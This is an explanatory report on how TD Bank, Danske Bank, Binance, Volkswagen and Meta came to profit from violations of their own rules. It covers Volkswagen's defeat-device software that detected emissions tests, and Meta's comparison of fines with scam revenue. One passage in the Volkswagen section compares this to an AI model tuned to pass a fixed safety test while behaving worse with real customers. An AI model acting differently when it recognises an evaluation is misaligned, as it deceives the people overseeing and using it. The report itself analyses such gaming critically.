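TD's software didn't screen 92% of transactions, which made up 74% of the total value. The average unscreened payment was therefore about $1,250, and the average screened one about $5,000. The bank later couldn't find any record of the analysis behind its decision to leave out domestic electronic transfers, although a bank that had decided to concentrate on its riskiest payments might have similar figures. TD told a regulator that it had always rated these transfers as low-risk, but FinCEN found that this was incorrect, and the bank's own 2012 assessment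 had rated them as medium-risk.

In about 2011, TD also turned off several scenarios that looked for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust them and turn them back on. They stayed off until late 2022. While they were off, a criminal network posing as a wholesaler of diamonds, gold and jewellery deposited more than $122 million in cash in one account, and the software produced no alerts on the account. The Department of Justice calculated that one of the disabled scenarios would have produced about 161 alerts in 13 months.

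In other cases the bank's screening could hardly ever catch anything. In 2017 the bank began offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone. Three years later it added Zelle payments to two scenarios designed for wires, which flagged a personal account that received at least $10,000, or sent at least $9,000, within five business days. But Zelle users could transfer no more than $10,000 in any 30 days, so almost nobody could trigger an alert with ordinary Zelle payments. Executives told the OCC in 2021 that the bank was monitoring Zelle with scenarios, which was literally true. Later that year managers put on hold a scenario built for Zelle. According to FinCEN, they wrote that developing new scenarios was "regrettable spend" unless absolutely required. The bank introduced the scenario in February 2023, when it was already under investigation.

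Technical problems explain part of the delay. TD began upgrading its monitoring software in late 2016 and paused all changes to the scenarios during the work. Engineers often freeze a system like this to avoid breaking it. The bank planned to finish by October 2017 but took until December 2019. FinCEN attributes the overrun to technical faults, poor planning, and a shortage of staff and money. At one point somebody refused a request for more computer memory because of the cost. The bank then decided to replace the system and froze the scenarios again.

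TD admitted in its plea agreement that it had stopped adding scenarios by 2014, but FinCEN's order lists a dozen new ones between 2013 and 2015, covering terrorist financing, foreign currency and high-risk countries. If FinCEN's dates are right, the bank was still improving its software for a year or two after the 2013 fine.

TD also stopped testing whether its thresholds were too high. Staff do this by checking payments just below a threshold and counting how many they should have reported. In February 2018 another American bank settled with the Department of Justice, partly because it had stopped these tests. A senior TD officer assured an internal committee that TD did "a lot of analysis" of this kind, but TD had effectively stopped by then, and it tested one of its roughly 40 scenarios over the next five years.

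### What TD's staff knew

The most visible customer was Da Ying Sze, whose network moved about $474 million through TD between January 2018 and February 2021. He carried cash into branches, sometimes more than $1 million in a day, and paid it into accounts in other people's names. He also gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000. In February 2021 one branch employee asked a colleague, "How is that not money laundering", and the colleague replied, "oh it 100% is". Sze told investigators that he had tried many banks and that TD was by far the most permissive.

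Branch staff could refer suspicious customers to a central team, but that team was understaffed, partly because of the flat budget. In August 2020, to reduce paperwork, a manager let the team tell branches to stop sending referrals about customers they had already reported, unless the activity changed or went on for more than 60 days. The new procedure broke the bank's own policy, and several branch staff took the instruction to mean that the bank accepted Sze's activity.

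Other failures had little to do with money. In 2020, the officer responsible for the American programme received regular reports that listed companies in Sze's network as extreme outliers. She said she didn't read them carefully because she assumed other executives were getting them too, but she was the only recipient. The bank's form for reporting cash filled in the account holder's name automatically, which made it easy for staff to leave out the person at the counter. TD filed 564 reports, covering about $413 million, that failed to name Sze.

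Concern for the "customer experience" also played a part. In April 2019 analysts at TD noticed that customers were paying money into American accounts and withdrawing it from cash machines in Colombia, where the bank had no branches. They recommended training the branches involved, looking for corrupt employees and reconsidering the rules for opening accounts. Managers who met that September acknowledged that the criminals were moving to TD because other banks had shut them out. The bank then dropped proposed changes in its branches because they might inconvenience customers and would need more staff. Withdrawals in Colombia rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021. FinCEN credits the bank with introducing a manual check two years after the first warnings, which led to some reports and closed accounts. Meanwhile, five employees had been opening accounts for launderers, often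 for bribes, and the bank didn't discover their role until police arrested one of them in October 2023.

Accounts stayed open long after the bank had decided to close them. For much of the period, one employee handled thousands of closure requests a year. Between 2018 and 2021, closing an account took nearly four months on average, and customers the bank had decided to remove made another $5.16 billion of transactions.

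Some employees joked about these failures. TD advertised itself as "America's Most Convenient Bank", and one employee explained the bank's failure to stop a laundering method with "we r the most convenient bank lol". In October 2021 a technologist asked a manager what "the bad guys" had to say about TD, and the manager replied, "Easy target". These messages show that some staff understood the problem. The 2019 email about underspending is better evidence about the people who set the budget, because it went to the executive responsible for it.

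### The penalties and what has happened since

In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included money laundering, and its American parent company pleaded guilty to related offences. The law allows a fine of up to $500,000 for each day that a bank lacks a working anti-money-laundering programme. Latham & Watkins' *Landmark Bank Secrecy Act Resolution Signals Increasing Focus on Banks’ Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) notes that prosecutors had never before sought the maximum. The period from the start of 2014 to the end of October 2023 has 3,591 days, so the maximum came to about $1.8 billion. Jonathan Rusch explains in a commentary published by NYU that prosecutors took off 20% for partial cooperation and reform. They took off about $2 million more because the bank had taken back bonuses from its chief executive and others, which left a fine of $1.43 billion. The bank also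 forfeited $452 million.

The reduction might have been larger if TD had told prosecutors about the gap in its monitoring while it was supposed to be cooperating. The total, including penalties from FinCEN, the OCC and the Federal Reserve, came to about $3.09 billion after the agencies credited some payments against each other.

The OCC also limited the bank's growth. According to the OCC's *Fact Sheet* (2024), while the order lasts, TD's American banks may not hold more assets than the roughly $434 billion they held on 30 September 2024. If they miss the deadlines for reform, the OCC can make them cut their assets by up to 7%, and by up to another 7% for each further year. The bank needs the OCC's clearance to open a branch, and its board must justify how much the bank is spending on the reforms before it pays a dividend.

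TD responded by shrinking its American assets, which had fallen by $48 billion to $386 billion by July 2025, according to American Banker's *TD Bank has shrunk U.S. assets by $48B since asset cap*. This gave it room to expand in more profitable lines without breaching the cap. The cap was still in force in 2026, and the bank expected to spend $500 million on the reforms that financial year, according to American Banker's *Strong U.S. results drive bottom line growth for TD*.

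It actually spent $561 million. On 3 December 2026 the chief executive, Raymond Chun, called the work the bank's "top priority" and said he was confident it would carry out the planned management actions in 2027. The bank expects the cost to fall to between $350 million and $400 million next year, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026), and wants to open 100 more American branches by the end of 2028 if regulators agree. Chun also said the group had beaten its target for annual cost savings by almost 90%, with about half of the excess coming from outside suppliers and other spending controls. The group is again under pressure to cut costs while it rebuilds a programme that cost-cutting damaged, although nothing suggests that these savings came from anti-money-laundering work.

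On behalf of the Department of Justice and FinCEN, independent monitors are checking that the bank carries out its promises. The Department of Justice term is three years and the FinCEN term is four, so unless the agencies end them early, they will last until at least late 2027 and late 2028.

### Danske Bank's Estonian branch

Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, acquired its Estonian business in 2007 when it bought the Finnish bank Sampo. Much of the business came from customers based outside Estonia, many of them companies with links to Russia and other former Soviet states. Danske later hired the law firm Bruun & Hjejle to investigate. The firm's report, published in September 2018, identified about 10,000 customers in the Estonian branch's non-resident portfolio and about 5,000 others with similar features. Together they had moved about €200 billion through the branch between 2007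 and 2015. That sum covers all their payments, so it isn't an estimate of laundered money. But the investigators had examined about 6,200 of the customers, starting with the riskiest, and considered the vast majority suspicious.

Danske had reason to worry from the beginning. In 2007 Russia's central bank warned that clients of the Estonian bank were regularly taking part in transactions of doubtful origin, worth billions of roubles a month. The following year head office abandoned a plan to move its Baltic business onto the group's computer systems because the move would cost too much. The Estonian branch therefore stayed outside the group's transaction monitoring, and head office staff would have struggled to check its records because many were in Estonian or Russian.

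The branch's profits were another warning. In 2011 it held about 0.5% of the group's assets but produced about 11% of the group's pre-tax profit. The US securities regulator later alleged that non-resident customers had generated as much as 99% of the branch's profits.

Part of this difference had an innocent explanation. A branch that earns fees from moving money needs far fewer assets than one that lends for mortgages, and bad loans had depressed profits in the rest of the group that year. But neither fact explains why the customers were there. A company with no business in Estonia could have used a bank at home or in a large financial centre, and other banks should have competed for such lucrative clients until the profits fell. When profits stay high, the bank is most likely either offering something its rivals can't match or accepting customers they refuse. Danske's managers could have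 found out which by asking who owned the fifty most profitable customers, what those customers sold and why they needed an Estonian account.

Howard Wilkinson, who ran the branch's trading business, asked questions like these about one customer. In December 2013 he reported to senior staff in Copenhagen that the branch was knowingly dealing with a British partnership that had filed false accounts. He later sent reports about other customers. Danske sent internal auditors to Estonia in early 2014, and they found that the branch had failed to identify the real owners of some customers. A branch employee told them that naming the owners could cause trouble for the customers if the Russian authorities asked for information.

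Bruun & Hjejle concluded that Danske never properly investigated Wilkinson's allegations. The bank chose to wind the portfolio down gradually and didn't finish until around the end of 2015. At a board meeting in June 2014, after the warnings had reached head office, the chief executive advised against a faster exit because it might reduce the price Danske could get for the business. This is a written record of a financial reason for keeping the customers, but it doesn't show how much of Wilkinson's evidence the chief executive had seen.

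The law firm found that the chairman, the board and the chief executive had not breached their legal duties to the bank. That conclusion may deserve more caution than the account of events, since the bank was paying for the investigation. But Danish prosecutors dropped their own case against the chief executive in 2021. In 2018 Danske acknowledged that it had failed to meet its responsibilities and said it would give away its gross income from the customers. It estimated this income at 1.5 billion kroner (about €200 million), which is roughly €1 for every €1,000 the customers moved. In December 2022 the bank pleaded guilty in the United States to deceiving American banks about the branch's controls and agreed to forfeit about $2 billion.

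### Binance's American customers

Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, would have avoided most of its trouble with American law if it had followed its own rule. In 2019 it changed its terms to exclude American customers and announced a separate exchange for them. When it pleaded guilty in November 2023, it admitted that it had deliberately kept many of them on its main exchange.

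Binance cared most about a small group of very large traders, whom it called VIPs. They paid a great deal in fees, and some of them constantly offered to buy and sell, which made it easier for other customers to find somebody to trade with. Losing a few of them could therefore drive away many smaller customers. Changpeng Zhao, the founder and chief executive, had told employees that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". Staff contacted American VIPs and encouraged them to present themselves as foreign, for example by opening a new account through a company registered abroad.

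Binance knew that its ban on US customers wasn't working. In September 2020 an internal report attributed about 16% of its registered users to the United States, more than any other country. The next month's report relabelled those users "UNKWN". Until August 2021 customers could also open some accounts with only an email address, so the company often had no documents showing where they lived. One compliance employee joked that Binance needed a banner inviting people who found it too hard to launder drug money elsewhere.

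Binance earned about $1.6 billion from American users between August 2017 and October 2022. Some of that came in before the 2019 ban, so the total overstates what Binance earned by breaking its own terms. But American law applied throughout, because a company that moves money for Americans has to register and run an anti-money-laundering programme wherever it is based. Binance agreed to pay about $4.3 billion. It said publicly that it had grown very fast, made misguided decisions and lacked adequate compliance controls when it started. It also pointed out that the American authorities had not accused it of taking customers' funds. Zhao pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme, resigned and served four months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in October 2025.

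Binance's explanation fits the early years, when a small company attracted customers faster than it could hire people to check them. It doesn't fit the treatment of the VIPs, because staff had to do extra work to identify the American traders, contact them and help them look foreign.

### Saving costs, keeping customers and hiding them

Money weakened the rules in a different way at each company. TD gained mostly from the spending it avoided. The bank earned ordinary fees from its customers, and its plea documents contain no sign that executives wanted launderers' business in particular. An auditor searching TD's accounts for suspiciously profitable customers would probably have missed the problem. The clues were in a budget that stayed flat while payments, products and overdue alerts increased.

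At Danske the profit came from the customers who should have been investigated, and head office could see from the group's ordinary accounts, without a whistleblower, how unusual that profit was. But the profit also gave managers a reason not to look closely, because investigating those customers properly would probably have meant losing them. TD's executives, by contrast, could have fixed much of their problem by spending more, and would have kept nearly all their customers.

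Binance could have complied by enforcing its published ban on American customers. Its treatment of VIPs is also the hardest of the three cases to describe as drift, since it kept them by helping them get round the ban. TD's managers postponed one project after another, and Danske inherited its customers and was slow to give them up. Both banks also misled outsiders. TD told its regulator that better monitoring was on the way, and Danske deceived American banks about its controls. But at Binance the ban itself was part of the deception from early on, because it let the company claim to have no American customers while its staff worked to keep the largest ones.

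## How did Volkswagen come to cheat emissions tests, and how was it found out?

A car maker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a new model in the United States. The car maker tests the car by a published procedure and submits the results, which must fall within the limits for nitrogen oxides and other pollutants. It must also describe and justify any feature that senses driving conditions and adjusts the emissions controls. Some of these features are legal, such as one that prevents engine damage. A defeat device is software or hardware that makes the controls work differently in a test than on the road, and the EPA won't certify a car that has one.

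Between 2009 and 2015 Volkswagen sold about 585,000 diesel cars with defeat devices in the United States. The most detailed account of how this happened is the statement of facts in the US Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, which the company accepted as true in January 2017. According to the BBC's *VW papers shed light on emissions scandal*, the statement draws heavily on an investigation that Volkswagen commissioned from a law firm. The statement identifies individual managers only by letters, and they did not sign it.

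### Clean enough to pass, attractive enough to sell

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers were designing a two-litre diesel engine for the American market, where selling diesel cars was an important strategic goal for the company. Stricter limits on nitrogen oxides were due to take full effect with the 2007 model year. The managers in charge realised that they could not design a diesel that met the new limits and also attracted enough customers, so they had engineers write software to cheat emissions tests.

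Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, faced a similar conflict with its larger three-litre engine. Its cars cleaned their exhaust by injecting AdBlue, a solution of urea in water. Injecting more removes more nitrogen oxides, but the car then needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. A bigger tank would have taken space from the boot, and Audi thought American buyers cared about boot space and long intervals between services. Its engineers programmed the cars to inject less AdBlue on the road than in a test.

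Volkswagen borrowed the idea of software with two modes from Audi. On 17 May 2006, an engineer warned colleagues by email that Audi's function was "pure" cycle-beating and could "absolutely not be used" in the American project as it stood. That autumn, lower-level engineers took their objections to the head of engine development. After hearing what the software did, he decided to go ahead and told those present, in substance, not to get caught. The disagreements continued under his successor. He approved the project after a contentious meeting in October 2007, knowing that the cars could pass emissions tests only with the defeat device.

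### How the software recognised a test

In the official test, a car runs through a published sequence of speeds on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. Every car follows the same sequence, so differences in results should come from the cars and not the driving. But the fixed sequence also makes the test easy to recognise, because software can compare the car's speed with the published sequence, which a driver on an ordinary road would almost never reproduce by chance.

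When Volkswagen's software detected a test, the car ran in what engineers called "dyno mode" and met the limit. Otherwise it ran in "street mode", with much weaker emissions controls. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts emissions in that mode at up to 40 times the limit. A technician could therefore have run the official test honestly and recorded the results accurately, and the report would still have been misleading about the car's emissions on the road.

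Around 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the software was leaving the cars in dyno mode on the road, overstressing an exhaust system that wasn't designed for it. If they were right, Volkswagen couldn't have made these cars legal just by leaving the emissions controls on, because the hardware wouldn't have lasted.

In July 2012 the engineers explained the problem to two senior managers. Each manager told them to destroy the document they had used to illustrate it. The engineers then made the software better at telling a test from a real journey. They set the cars to start in street mode and switch to dyno mode only when the software detected a test. They also made the software check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since drivers don't turn it on a dynamometer. Some employees objected again and asked for a decision from higher up. In April 2013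 the head of engine development for the whole company approved the change. Volkswagen put the new software into new cars and later, during maintenance, into cars that customers already owned. Employees told customers and regulators that the update was meant to improve the cars.

### Three cars on Californian roads

The study that exposed Volkswagen began as a small research contract from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation that wanted to know how much European-style diesel cars polluted on American roads. Engineers at West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000 for the work and received about $69,000, according to conference slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

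In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues tested three cars, labelled A, B and C. Car A had a trap that stored nitrogen oxides, and the other two injected urea. The team found no fault codes in the cars, then fitted a portable system that measured the exhaust as the car moved. They drove five routes in California: a motorway into Los Angeles, one route in each of the centres of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and a rural road climbing towards Mount Baldy. They also drove car B nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State.

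Car A emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides on the five routes, and car B 5 to 20 times. Car C stayed at or below the limit except on the hilly route, where it emitted about ten times the limit. The university's news service, WVU Today, later identified cars A and B as Volkswagens in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

High emissions on the road could have had an innocent cause, so the laboratory results mattered most. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) put cars A and B through the official test at its facility in El Monte, and both passed. Car A emitted 0.022 grams per kilometre, against a limit of about 0.043. On the road, it emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much as it had in the laboratory.

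Some ordinary explanations did not fit the results well. The official test includes a cold start, which usually raises emissions, whereas the road tests began with a warm engine and so should have produced lower readings. A fault in the cars was unlikely, since they had passed in the laboratory. Car C stayed within the limit in much ordinary driving, which made it less likely that the portable equipment was reading too high and showed that a diesel with urea injection could do so. But Car C also exceeded the limit on the hills, which showed that a high reading doesn't prove cheating. Car B fell below the limit when cruising steadily on flat motorway. Thompson and colleagues confined their conclusions to the three cars tested.

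### From the study to the admission

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014 and set up a task force to answer the regulators' questions. Senior managers decided to conceal the defeat device while appearing to cooperate. For more than a year, the company offered repairs and explanations without disclosing the real cause. In October 2014, employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical issues explained the difference between road and laboratory results.

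CARB kept asking more specific questions and ran further tests of its own, but it still depended partly on the company's word. In January 2015 it refused to approve Audi's three-litre cars for the 2016 model year until Audi confirmed that they didn't have the same problem. On 24 March Audi employees falsely told CARB that the cars didn't, and CARB approved them the next day.

The regulators' greatest leverage was their power to stop sales. They threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 models, so further delay would have cost the company money. Managers still approved a script that concealed the defeat device for a meeting with CARB on 19 August 2015. One employee ignored the instructions and told CARB that some of the cars treated their emissions differently on a dynamometer than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted to using the device on 3 September, and the EPA announced the violation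 on 18 September.

Volkswagen admitted the cheating in stages. On 2 November, the EPA accused it of cheating with the three-litre engines too, and Volkswagen denied this the same day. Audi admitted it 17 days later.

In the days before the formal admission, an in-house lawyer told engineers that an order to preserve documents was about to arrive and that they should check what they had. Several took this as advice to delete files. About 40 Volkswagen and Audi employees deleted thousands of documents, and at least two asked an outside engineering company to do the same. Volkswagen later recovered many of the files and reported the deletions to prosecutors.

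Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements. The US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists a criminal fine of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, on top of earlier settlements worth $15.7 billion. An engineering contractor, IAV, agreed to pay $35 million for its part in developing the software. Prosecutors based that sum on what IAV could afford, according to IAV's *Plea Agreement* with the US Department of Justice.

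### The people and the courts

James Liang, an engineer who had helped make the defeat device work, pleaded guilty in the United States in September 2016. He admitted helping to deceive regulators even after they began asking about the road tests, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Pleads Guilty for His Role in Conspiracy*. Oliver Schmidt, who had run Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan, pleaded guilty the following year and received a seven-year prison sentence.

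In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former managers of fraud. It sentenced Jens Hadler, who American prosecutors say approved the project at the 2007 meeting, to four and a half years in prison. Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025) reported that Hanno Jelden, another senior engineer, received two years and seven months. Heinz-Jakob Neusser, a former head of development, received a suspended sentence of one year and three months, according to The Guardian's *Four former Volkswagen managers convicted of fraud in ‘dieselgate’ trial* (2025). The fourth defendant's sentence was also suspended.

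Those verdicts aren't final, because appeals are pending. The last of the five large fraud trials in Braunschweig began on 24 November 2026, against six former managers and employees. Prosecutors accuse them of knowing about the device and failing to stop production and sales. Hearings are scheduled until December 2028. idowa's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* (2026) reports that four trials are now running in parallel.

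How much Volkswagen's top leaders knew remains unsettled. The managers in the statement of facts ranked below the company's main management board. German prosecutors allege that Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive until 2015, knew of the software well before the EPA's announcement. Winterkorn says he learned of it only shortly beforehand, according to ABC News' *Former Volkswagen boss Winterkorn goes on trial over diesel cars*. AP's *German court suspends diesel scandal trial of former Volkswagen CEO Winterkorn* (2025) reported that a German court suspended his trial in July 2025 because of his health.

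Volkswagen also has yet to resolve what its executives owe the company. In 2021 its shareholders approved a settlement under which Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, would pay €4.1 million towards damage of about €300 million. A German appeal court ruled that approval invalid in October 2026, according to Abendzeitung's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef* (2026).

About 90,000 owners sued Volkswagen in England. The High Court ruled that the company's software was a defeat device, and Volkswagen settled in 2022. A larger case, on behalf of about 1.6 million people, concerns many other manufacturers as well. In July 2026 the court ruled on cars from five groups, none of them Volkswagen, and rejected most of the main allegations. It found against one Mercedes device and one fuel-injection strategy in some Peugeot-Citroën cars.

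The High Court's ruling in *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026) depended on its definition of a defeat device, which must be intended to make the emissions controls work differently when it senses a test. It isn't enough that the controls work less well outside the test, and both sides agreed that the cars didn't have to meet the laboratory limits on the road. The American definition is broader and can cover a feature that weakens the controls in normal driving without a good reason. One claimant, quoted by the law firm Leigh Day, called the English definition "overly restrictive" and wants the appeal courts to consider it.

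### When the company sets its own test

Volkswagen's case fits planned fraud better than drift, although the same commercial pressure lay behind it. Its managers knew about the cheating before the first car went on sale. The company committed the violation itself, in every affected car it sold, and advertised the cars as "clean diesel", whereas at Meta and TD Bank, scammers and money launderers broke rules that the companies had failed to enforce. Meta could also reduce its income from banned adverts gradually, but Volkswagen couldn't have sold any of these cars if it had told regulators the truth.

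The closest parallel at Meta is when it removed scam adverts from the searches regulators were likely to run. At both companies, staff improved the result of a check much more than they reduced the harm the check was supposed to measure.

A company that designs, runs and reports its own tests can make this mistake without intending to. Engineers who know the exact test and need to pass it will tend to improve the product under the test's conditions first. An AI developer that adjusts a model until it does well on a fixed set of safety questions could end up with a model that behaves worse with real customers.

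Independent testers can miss this kind of cheating if they repeat the same test. CARB had no stake in Volkswagen's sales, yet the two cars passed in its laboratory. The discrepancy appeared because researchers also measured the cars under conditions the software didn't recognise as a test. A company can do something similar by keeping some test conditions from the designers, varying them and comparing the results with those from ordinary use. Volkswagen's 2017 civil settlement required it to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment the researchers had used.

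Engineers at Volkswagen already knew the truth and had told their managers, so better internal tests would not have been enough. The results also have to reach somebody who can stop a launch and doesn't depend on its success.

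## Did these companies calculate that violations paid, or drift without deciding?

A company can end up earning money from what its own rules forbid because its managers calculated that this would be profitable, or it can drift there without anyone doing the calculation. The difference matters for prevention because a larger fine may change the mind of a manager who is comparing fines with income, but may not affect one who hasn't made the comparison.

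### When a violation pays

The economist Gary Becker (1968) argued in *Crime and Punishment* that offenders weigh gains against risks much as people do in other decisions. Let *G* be the gain from a violation, *p* the probability of punishment and *F* the size of the penalty. For someone who is indifferent to risk, the violation pays when

*G* > *p* × *F*.

To deter it, the authorities need a penalty larger than *G* ÷ *p*.

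Suppose a haulage firm saves €500 each time it overloads a lorry, and inspectors catch one overloaded lorry in 20. The fine has to exceed €10,000 to make overloading unprofitable on average. If inspectors only made the firm hand back the €500 when they caught it, which is called disgorgement, the firm would keep 95% of its gains on average. Disgorgement alone deters a calculating company only if the authorities catch every violation.

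Delay further increases the required penalty. If the company can earn 10% a year on its money, a fine paid eight years after the violation costs it less than half as much as the same fine paid immediately, so the authorities would need to more than double the fine to make up for the delay.

Becker's formula also treats the company as one person. In practice, a manager may collect a bonus for this year's revenue and leave before the company pays the fine, so a violation that loses money for the shareholders can still benefit the manager who allows it.

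### Meta's comparison of fines with revenue

Meta's staff made a comparison very close to Becker's. In one internal document, they treated fines over scam adverts as certain and expected penalties of up to $1 billion, according to the Reuters articles in the Pulitzer Prizes collection. In Becker's terms, *p* was 1 and *F* was at most $1 billion. The company was earning about $7 billion a year from high-risk scam adverts. In November 2024 staff wrote that half a year of that revenue, $3.5 billion, would almost certainly exceed "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads".

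The $7 billion is revenue rather than profit, so it overstates *G*. Meta's operating profit in 2024 was about 42% of its revenue, and at that rate the scam adverts would have earned it about $2.9 billion. If other advertisers had replaced half of that profit after a crackdown, the gain would fall to about $1.5 billion, which is still more than the largest fine Meta expected. Making both reductions probably understates the gain, because Meta needs much the same staff and data centres whether or not it sells a particular advert.

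If the $1 billion in fines was an annual cost, tolerating the adverts was profitable as long as Meta gained more than a seventh of the revenue they brought in. Reuters doesn't give the period the fines were meant to cover. If it was several years, Meta would have needed to gain an even smaller share.

The comparison leaves out other costs. Users who lose money may stop trusting the platforms, and honest advertisers may not want to appear beside scams. Meta's staff also estimated that proposed rules in Europe and Britain, which would make the company liable for its users' scam losses, could cost it up to $9.3 billion. In 2025, Meta gave scams the highest possible score in its internal ranking of risks. So Meta thought scams could cost it more than $1 billion.

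American accounting rules require companies to record legal losses that they consider probable and can estimate, and a well-run company would think about its fines anyway. An estimate of future fines is therefore evidence of wrongdoing only if somebody used it to decide how much fraud to tolerate. The November 2024 document comes close to showing that Meta did this, because it also records that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent, rather than voluntarily vet advertisers more strictly. Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, said that acting only when forced isn't the company's policy.

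### What happened when Taiwan raised the price

If Meta was calculating, it should have behaved differently where the penalty was larger. Taiwan is close to a test of this. In 2023, after a sharp rise in adverts for investment scams, it passed a law requiring platforms to verify the identity of anyone advertising financial products. Regulators also wanted Meta to respond to fraud reports within 24 hours. Meta asked for more time and got it, but over the following months it still failed to satisfy the regulators.

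In 2024 Taiwan's regulators demanded that the large platforms verify all advertisers, and told Meta it would be fined $180,000 for every unverified scam advert it ran. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its entire profit in Taiwan, and that leaving the country would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta then rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadlines.

A rough calculation shows why staff took the threat so seriously. They estimated that about 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke its rules, which implies total sales there of about $1.9 billion. If Meta's profit margin in Taiwan matched its worldwide margin, about 4,400 unverified scam adverts in a year would have wiped out its profit there. A platform that carries many scams could reach that total quickly. Regulators could also detect violations fairly easily by finding a scam advert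 and asking Meta who had placed it.

Scam advertising fell, though it is hard to say by how much. Taiwan's digital ministry credits its stricter rules with cutting adverts for investment scams by 96% and adverts impersonating other people by 94%. In its own tests, Meta found that verification immediately reduced scam adverts by up to 29% in the countries that required it. Meta's figure seems the better guide to the effect of verification alone, because the ministry's figures cover two categories of scam over a longer period, in which Taiwan also scanned Meta's adverts with its own AI system and opened a website for reporting fraud. Both the ministry and Meta had an interest in the results they reported. Compliance wasn't perfect, and Taiwan fined Meta about $590,000 for four violations in 2025.

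Many of the scams moved to other countries, and Meta recovered much of the income it had lost. Advertisers often target several countries at once, and when Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same adverts more often in the advertiser's other target countries. Staff wrote in March 2025 that the revenue had been "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and that the harm would move in the same way.

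This means that complying in Taiwan cost Meta less than the fall in Taiwanese scams suggests, so the case is weaker evidence of what Meta would give up under pressure. It also means that a country can protect its own residents partly by pushing scams onto people abroad. Meta's staff saw this and wrote that the company had to enforce verification globally to fight scams instead of relocating them. They planned to announce worldwide verification in the first half of 2025, postponed the announcement and then cancelled it. The documents show that the leadership had changed its mind, but not why.

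### The penalties of 2026

In 2026 courts and state governments demanded far more than $1 billion from Meta. These cases show how wrong a company can be about *F*, though they concern child safety and privacy, so they don't directly test what Meta expected to pay over scam adverts.

In March a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled the public about the risks its platforms posed to young users. The penalty was $375 million, or 75,000 violations at the legal maximum of $5,000 each, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice. KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that in August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to address the harm. That brought the total to nearly $942 million, according to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*. Meta has said it will appeal both decisions.

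On 26 August Meta settled with nearly all the other states. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, puts the total at $17 billion, while Meta (2026) puts it at about $18 billion, mainly because Meta added two agreements together. Wildstein, in *Meta to pay New Jersey at least $525 million*, reports between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion for claims about harm to young people, and more than $460 million for claims that Facebook shared users' private information with outsiders. These included Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that used the data to target voters with adverts.

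Meta says it will definitely pay about $12.7 billion, which agrees with the $12.19 billion in Greenwich Free Press' *CT Attorney General Tong Announces Landmark $17.1 Billion Multistate Settlement with Meta* once the privacy money is added. Meta will pay the rest only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits for teenagers and pay matching sums. Connecticut's attorney general adds Snapchat to the condition. The larger totals still differ by about $400 million. Meta lists Texas among the states that joined, but the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) doesn't, which may explain some of the difference.

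Meta agreed to the settlement, so it isn't under appeal, but it still needed a judge's approval when the states announced it. The $12.7 billion in payments runs over ten years, an average of about $1.3 billion a year, or 0.6% of the $201 billion Meta took in during 2025. The company expected to record a cost of about $10 billion immediately, which is roughly what ten equal payments are worth today at an interest rate of 5%.

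New Mexico refused to join the privacy settlement and took its own case to trial. On 21 October a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. According to *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* (Knauth and Novak Jones, 2026), the jury found 26 statements by Meta and its leaders misleading. It multiplied them by the number of people in the state who might have seen them and counted more than 43 million violations. At $5,000 each, the maximum penalty was $219 billion. The state had asked for $35 billion to $40 billion, and Meta had argued for no more than $3.45 billion.

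Meta says it is confident of winning on appeal, and the experts Knauth and Novak Jones consulted thought it had a strong argument for a smaller penalty. The jury did not establish that any particular resident saw or relied on the statements. The count covered people who didn't use Facebook and included the same person many times. But according to *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026), the debt grows by 15% a year until Meta pays it, which would add $3.75 billion in the first year.

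Both New Mexico juries had the same maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, but one counted 75,000 violations and the other nearly 600 times as many. The total penalty under such a law depends mostly on what a court counts as one violation, which a company can't know in advance. Rhode Island is also seeking a penalty for each violation in its suit over scam adverts. If the court counted every showing of an advert, even a small penalty per violation would add up to an enormous total.

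In late 2024, an expectation of $1 billion had some basis. Fortune (2026) reports that the largest comparable settlement of the previous four years was Meta's own, for $1.4 billion in 2024. But the Federal Trade Commission had fined Facebook $5 billion over privacy in 2019, so Meta's staff had reason to know that American authorities could demand far more.

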